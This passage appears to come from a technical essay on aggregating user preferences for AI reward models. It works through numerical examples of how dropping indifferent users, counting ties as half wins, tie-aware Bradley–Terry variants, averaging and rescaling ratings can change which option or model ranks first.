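Deleting an indifferent user can change the ranking if, as in the earlier example, the rule adds ratings when there are three users but adds their square roots when there are two. A more realistic rule that weights users by group can have the same effect. Suppose A and C write in English and B writes in Welsh. The developer gives each language half the total weight and divides it equally among that language's users. In the original example, x is 3 points better than y for A and 2 points worse for B. With C in the data, A has a quarter of the weight and B has half, so A's weighted gain from x is 0.75, B's weighted loss is 1, and y wins. If the developer deletes C and recalculates the weights, A's gain rises to 1.5 and x wins. C rates x and y equally, so she affects the result only by sharing the English half of the weight with A. The developer can avoid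 this by calculating the weights once, from the full list of users, and keeping them after deleting an indifferent user.

More generally, under the assumptions of the additive theorem, deletion is safe only if the remaining users keep the same transforms, apart from a common change of unit and separate constants that cancel when options are compared. When C is held at a fixed level, the three-user rule ranks options by V_A + V_B, and deletion is safe only if the two-user rule gives the same ranking. That ranking determines the transforms up to those changes, so the two-user rule must also use V_A and V_B.

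This also gives a designer a reason to add ratings when there are only two users. Scoring each option by twice the lower rating plus the higher is strongly separable for two users, but it isn't additive. No additive rule for three users reduces to this rule when one user is removed, so a designer who wants to be able to delete indifferent users can't use it.

### Averages over changing groups

An average over a fixed list of users ranks options in the same order as a sum, but the two rankings can differ when the list depends on the option. Suppose two people would use the system under one policy, each at level 6, and only one person would use it under another, at level 7. The next table shows what happens when the average also includes ten people whom the choice doesn't affect.

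| Unaffected people included | Average with two users at 6 | Average with one user at 7 | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | One user at 7 |
| Ten at 0 | 1 | 0.64 | Two users at 6 |
| Ten at 4 | 4.33 | 4.27 | Two users at 6 |
| Ten at 5 | 5.17 | 5.18 | One user at 7 |

Both the presence of the ten and their level make a difference, though neither policy does anything for them.

This problem also arises in philosophical debates about how many people there should be. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Jeff McMahan objected in 1981, and Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that on this view a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were. A child who lives at level 6 raises the average if everyone else, including the Egyptians, averages 5, and lowers it if they average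 7. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk link this "Egyptology" objection to a principle similar to separability, since the couple's decision can't affect the Egyptians.

Adding ratings avoids the problem, because the totals differ by 5 whether or not the unaffected users are included. But a sum rewards a policy for attracting people, even if it serves them badly. Thirteen users at level 1 would have a higher total than either group in the table. A compromise is to subtract a fixed level from each user's rating before adding. With 5 subtracted, two users at 6 tie with one user at 7. Including a very large unaffected group in an average has nearly the same effect as subtracting that group's level, which is why the winner in the table changes just below 5. A designer who averages therefore subtracts a level without knowing it, and that level depends on people the decision doesn't affect.

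The comparison with population ethics is limited, because a chatbot policy rarely determines who exists. People who stop answering still have levels. Suppose two users both rate policy x at 6. Under policy y, one rates it 7 and the other stops using the system and is left at 3 with whatever she uses instead. The average among people who submit ratings is 6 for x and 7 for y, but among both users it is 6 for x and 5 for y. Averaging only the submitted ratings treats the user who left as if she had nothing at stake, although she is 3 points worse off under y. The developer should fix the list of users before looking at the options, and estimate the levels of those who don't respond.

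### Removing a user or removing her tie

With pairwise comparisons, a developer can delete the indifferent users, delete only their tied comparisons, or count each tie as half a win for each answer. Suppose three users rank the answers x, y, z from best to worst, two rank them y, z, x, and fifteen rank x and y equally, both above z. Everyone compares every pair. The first three rows score each answer by its number of wins. The last row adds up the shares it wins against each of the other two answers.

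| Treatment of the fifteen | Score of x | Score of y | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count their ties as half a win for each answer | 28.5 | 29.5 | y ahead by 0.09 |
| Delete them | 6 | 7 | y ahead by 0.30 |
| Drop only their ties and count every remaining judgement equally | 21 | 22 | y ahead by 0.29 |
| Drop only their ties and count every pair of answers equally | 1.5 | 1.4 | x ahead by 0.18 |

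Among the first five users, x beats y by one vote, but y gets five wins against z while x gets only three, so y leads by one win overall. The other fifteen users add equally to x's and y's wins against z, so y's lead stays the same in the first and third rows.

In the last row, dropping the ties leaves five judgements of x against y and twenty of each other pair. When every pair counts equally, x's lead of one vote out of five counts as 0.2, while y's advantage from its comparisons with z is now two votes out of twenty, or only 0.1. The fifteen indifferent users have thus diluted the evidence for y but not the evidence for x.

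They do so only because they have an opinion about z. If they liked all three answers equally, the developer would drop all their comparisons and y would come first. So under the last treatment, fifteen people's opinion of z determines which of two other answers ranks higher, even though they like those two equally.

Some form of weighting is common in practice. For example, *Arena-Rank*, the software behind LMArena's language model leaderboards, can reweight models with fewer comparisons. Developers using any such feature should check whether ties are still in the data when they calculate the weights.

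Counting every remaining judgement equally can also cause problems. Suppose another user ranks y first and ties x with z. Dropping her tie removes half a win from x but keeps y's win over z, so x and y no longer have the same number of comparisons with z. This uneven sampling can distort the fit, even though the developer showed every pair to everyone.

How ties are counted can also affect whether a new version meets a developer's fixed threshold. If 30 people prefer the new version, 20 prefer the old one and 50 record a tie, the new version wins 60% of the comparisons that have a winner. If each tie counts as half a win for each version, it gets 55%. A company that requires more than 58% would release the new version under the first method but not the second, although it ranks ahead of the old one under both.

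### Models that predict ties

Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to predict ties as well as wins. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two classic versions. In one, Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, people can't perceive small differences, so they report a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. If d is the reward of x minus the reward of y and α is the threshold, a user prefers x with probability σ(d − α), prefers y with probability σ(−d − α), and otherwise reports a tie.

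Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probabilities of the three results proportional to

e^(r(x)) for x, e^(r(y)) for y, and 2ν·e^((r(x) + r(y))/2) for a tie,

where ν controls how common ties are. The odds of x rather than y winning depend only on the two rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The models differ in how much an indifferent user affects the reward gap. In the earlier example, A picks x three times out of four, and C, who compares the two answers as often as A does, is indifferent. Suppose C now reports a tie every time.

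| Treatment of C's ties | Fitted reward of x minus that of y |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.10 |
| Half a win for each answer | 0.51 |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 0.72 |
| Davidson's model | 1.10 |

With only two answers, Davidson's model attributes C's ties entirely to ν, so C has no effect on the gap.

With more answers, the number of tie parameters the developer allows determines whether indifferent users affect the rewards. If all pairs share one ν, the best fit matches each answer's wins plus half its ties. The rewards therefore follow the Borda count, with ties as half wins, as long as everyone compares every pair. If each pair has its own ν, that parameter can account for all the pair's ties, so the rewards are the same as if the developer had dropped the ties and fitted the ordinary model.

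Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that one shared parameter fits real ties badly. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, the standard tie models had errors of more than 10% on the ties. Letting the parameter vary between pairs, with a restriction to prevent overfitting, reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. The better fit is a reason to prefer their model for predicting ties, but it doesn't show how much ties should influence the ranking. With Davidson's version, giving the tie parameters more freedom moves the ranking towards the one that dropping ties would give.

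### What developers do, and what experiments have found

Chen and colleagues report that Meta's developers discarded pairs of similar answers when they trained Llama 3 with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead keeps ties and counts each as half a vote for each answer. If three annotators choose A, one chooses B and four record a tie, A's label is 0.625. Dropping the ties would make it 0.75.

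Discarding ties loses information even when no indifferent user objects. If everyone is indifferent between x and y, ties are the only evidence about that pair, and without them the fitted rewards of x and y can be far apart. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, argues that training only on pairs with a winner leaves the rewards of equally good videos unconstrained. Some of these videos may get very high rewards by accident, and further training then pushes the video generator towards them. *SoliReward* uses ties to even out these rewards, but warns that wrongly pairing videos as ties makes the reward model less able to tell good from bad.

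Chen and colleagues tested how training on ties affects translation and summarization. For each sentence, a model produced 32 translations and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. Variants of DPO based on the two tie models avoided this decline and kept the trained models closer to the original model.

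On new translation pairs, a model trained only on clear pairs strongly favoured one side of most tied pairs. With the Rao–Kupper rule for classifying pairs and the weakest of three penalties for departing from the original model, it correctly classified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied pairs. The Rao–Kupper variant, trained on both kinds, correctly classified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of tied pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video, where a loss that allows for ties brought the rewards of tied pairs close together.

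Chen and colleagues gave ordinary DPO a winner for every tied pair, so their experiments don't show that counting a tie as half a win is harmful. *RENEW* (2026) tests half wins directly, in a method that learns to predict what will happen in simple puzzles. The method normally drops ties. Including them with a label of 0.5 slightly reduced the error in one puzzle and slightly increased it in another, and most differences were within the margin of error over five runs.

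The ties in the translation experiment and in *RENEW* also come from automatic scores, so they involve no disagreement between people. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human comparisons with recorded ties as a limitation and says they are expensive to collect.

Chatbot Arena does have such data. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three of its datasets, in which roughly 30 to 40% of comparisons are ties. Chess-style rating systems treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues stopped updating the ratings after ties, but still included ties among the outcomes to predict, prediction accuracy improved by an average of 0.5 to 3%, depending on the rating system. For the Bradley–Terry system on a web search dataset, it rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.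 Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random had no such benefit.

Many ties seem to result from the question and give little evidence about the models. Ties were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often they tied. For example, if two models both know the capital of France, a tie on that question is weak evidence about which one writes better poems.

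This is a reason for a developer who wants to predict future comparisons to give ties less weight, although the improvement is small. But ties on easy questions are useful to a developer who wants to know how much users would gain before paying to switch models, because they show that many users would gain nothing on those questions.

### Small losses that add up

Users may also report a tie when they have a small preference, as in Rao and Kupper's model. Since few people are exactly indifferent, a developer might ignore anyone who loses less than 0.5 points from a change.

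Suppose she considers ten changes in turn. Each takes 0.4 points from each of the same 100 users and gives 1 point to the same other user. She ignores the 100 users each time and approves every change. But if she compared the final version with the original, she would count the 100 users, because each had lost 4 points, and their total loss of 400 would outweigh the other user's gain of 10. Her rule therefore ranks each version above the one before it but the original above the last, and no reward can reproduce this cycle.

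Developers who update a model often and compare each version only with the previous one could make this mistake without choosing a threshold. The 100 users might see no difference and press the tie button each time. Dropping their ties leaves one vote for the change and none against. Counting each tie as half a win for each version gives 51 votes to 50, so the change still wins.

Making people choose could work better here than offering a tie button. If the ratings are on the scale of a Bradley–Terry reward, a user who loses 0.4 points will choose the new version about 40% of the time, so the expected result is about 41 votes for the change and 60 against. Forced choices are noisy, but the noise averages out across many people, so the small losses can be detected. However, a tie button makes it easier to tell indifferent users from divided ones.

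Comparing every version with the original would limit the damage, because the developer would reject the second change once the loss reached 0.8. But the first change would still lose 40 points in total for a gain of 1. If the ratings are good enough to add, she should count small losses at their actual size.

### Rescaling ratings to the same range

Some users spread their ratings from 0 to 10, while others stay between 4 and 6. To give them equal influence, a developer might rescale each user's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This method leaves out users who are exactly indifferent but gives full weight to users who are almost indifferent.

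| User | Ratings of x and y | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| B | 5.0 and 5.1 | 0 and 1 |
| C | 5.0 and 5.1 | 0 and 1 |

Before rescaling, A would gain 8 points from x, while B and C would lose 0.1 each. After rescaling, y wins by two to one, because with only two options the method is a majority vote.

If B's second rating fell from 5.1 to 5.001, B would still have a full vote. At exactly 5, rescaling would require dividing by zero, and any sensible fix would give both options the same score. B's influence therefore stays at its maximum as the preference shrinks, then drops to zero when the ratings are equal, so a rounding error could determine whether B has a full vote or none.

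B's weight also depends on which other answers are on the list. If B rates a third answer at 0, x and y become 0.98 and 1, so B has a fiftieth of the previous influence on the choice between them. Adding an awful answer that nobody would choose can therefore change which of the others wins.

The reason for rescaling still holds, since raw ratings may not share a unit. A better way to get a common unit is to have everyone rate the same two reference answers, chosen so that the difference between them plausibly matters about equally to each person. The developer can then measure each user's other preferences against that difference. A user who is nearly indifferent between x and y will have little influence on the choice between them, as she should. This method relies on an assumption about people that the ratings can't confirm, but so does rescaling, which assumes that the difference between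 each user's best and worst answers on the list matters equally to everyone.

### Ties, refusals and missing answers

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators could choose either answer, record a tie, or select "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label combines annotators who are indifferent because they find both answers equally bad with annotators who can't judge the answers and so haven't said how good or bad they are.

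When a strongly separable rule ranks two answers, "both bad" counts the same as any other tie, because how good or bad the user finds the two answers doesn't affect the ranking. That level does matter if the developer could discard both answers and generate new ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of 128,287 comparisons between chatbots, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. The 0 records the low level, but anyone who reads it as the result of a contest gives the other model a win that no user awarded it.

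Being unable to compare two answers is different from finding them equally good. Suppose a patient can't choose between a gentle answer and a blunt one about her illness, because she cares about both kindness and clarity. If she found them equally good, a slight improvement to the gentle answer, such as correcting a spelling mistake, would make her prefer it. But she may still be unable to choose. If a developer records a tie both before and after the correction, the blunt answer is tied with both versions of the gentle one, even though the corrected version is clearly better than the original. No set of scores can reproduce all three judgements.

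The additive theorem assumes completeness, so it doesn't cover this patient. The developer could ask her to rate kindness and clarity separately instead of recording a tie, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the two ratings.

A missing answer gives even less information. Suppose the developer asks 10 of 100 users to compare x and y, and 8 prefer x. Counting the other 90 as ties reduces x's share from 80% to 53%, just because she didn't ask them. If she chose the 10 at random, she should leave the others out and treat 80% as an estimate for everyone, with a wide margin of error.

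If people choose whether to answer, neither method is reliable. Suppose 40 users prefer x and all of them answer, while 60 prefer y and only half of them answer. If the silent users are dropped, x wins 40 to 30. If they are counted as ties, with half a vote for each option, x wins 55 to 45, although most users prefer y. A developer who knew the response rates could count each vote for y twice and recover the true result, but she would have to learn those rates from something other than the votes.

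Xiao and colleagues allow for missing comparisons by leaving them out of each person's recorded preferences. Under their version of the Pareto principle, x must rank above y if all the existing comparisons between them favour x. When only one person has compared the two, that person's choice counts as unanimous. The principle is a useful test of how a procedure treats the data it has, but users who haven't compared x and y may disagree with that choice.

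### When dropping is coherent

Under an additive rule, leaving out an indifferent user subtracts the same amount from both options' totals. A developer can rely on this if the following conditions hold:

1. The user finds the two options exactly equal, once her ratings include any unfairness that counts as a harm to her. A small loss, a refusal to compare and a missing answer don't meet this condition.
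2. The rule adds transformed ratings, and the remaining users keep the same transforms and relative weights after she leaves.
3. The ratings of both options come from the same list of users.
4. With pairwise comparisons, the developer removes all of the user's judgements when ranking the two answers, or keeps them all and counts ties as half wins. In either case, the fit must follow the Borda count, which requires balanced comparisons and a reward that can vary freely between answers.
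5. The developer needs only the order of the options. If the size of the gap matters, as it does when she mixes several reward signals, she should keep the original number of users in any average.
6. She leaves the user out only for pairs between which the user is indifferent.

The last condition matters because a user who is indifferent between two answers may still prefer a third. In the original example, C rates both x and y at 2, so the developer can compare them without C. Now suppose A, B and C rate a third answer, w, at 7, 4 and 9. With C included, w beats x by 20 to 14. If the developer has permanently deleted C, x beats w by 12 to 11.

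She can safely leave out different users for different pairs. If the transforms are fixed, each smaller comparison gives the same result as the sum over everyone, so the comparisons can't form a cycle.
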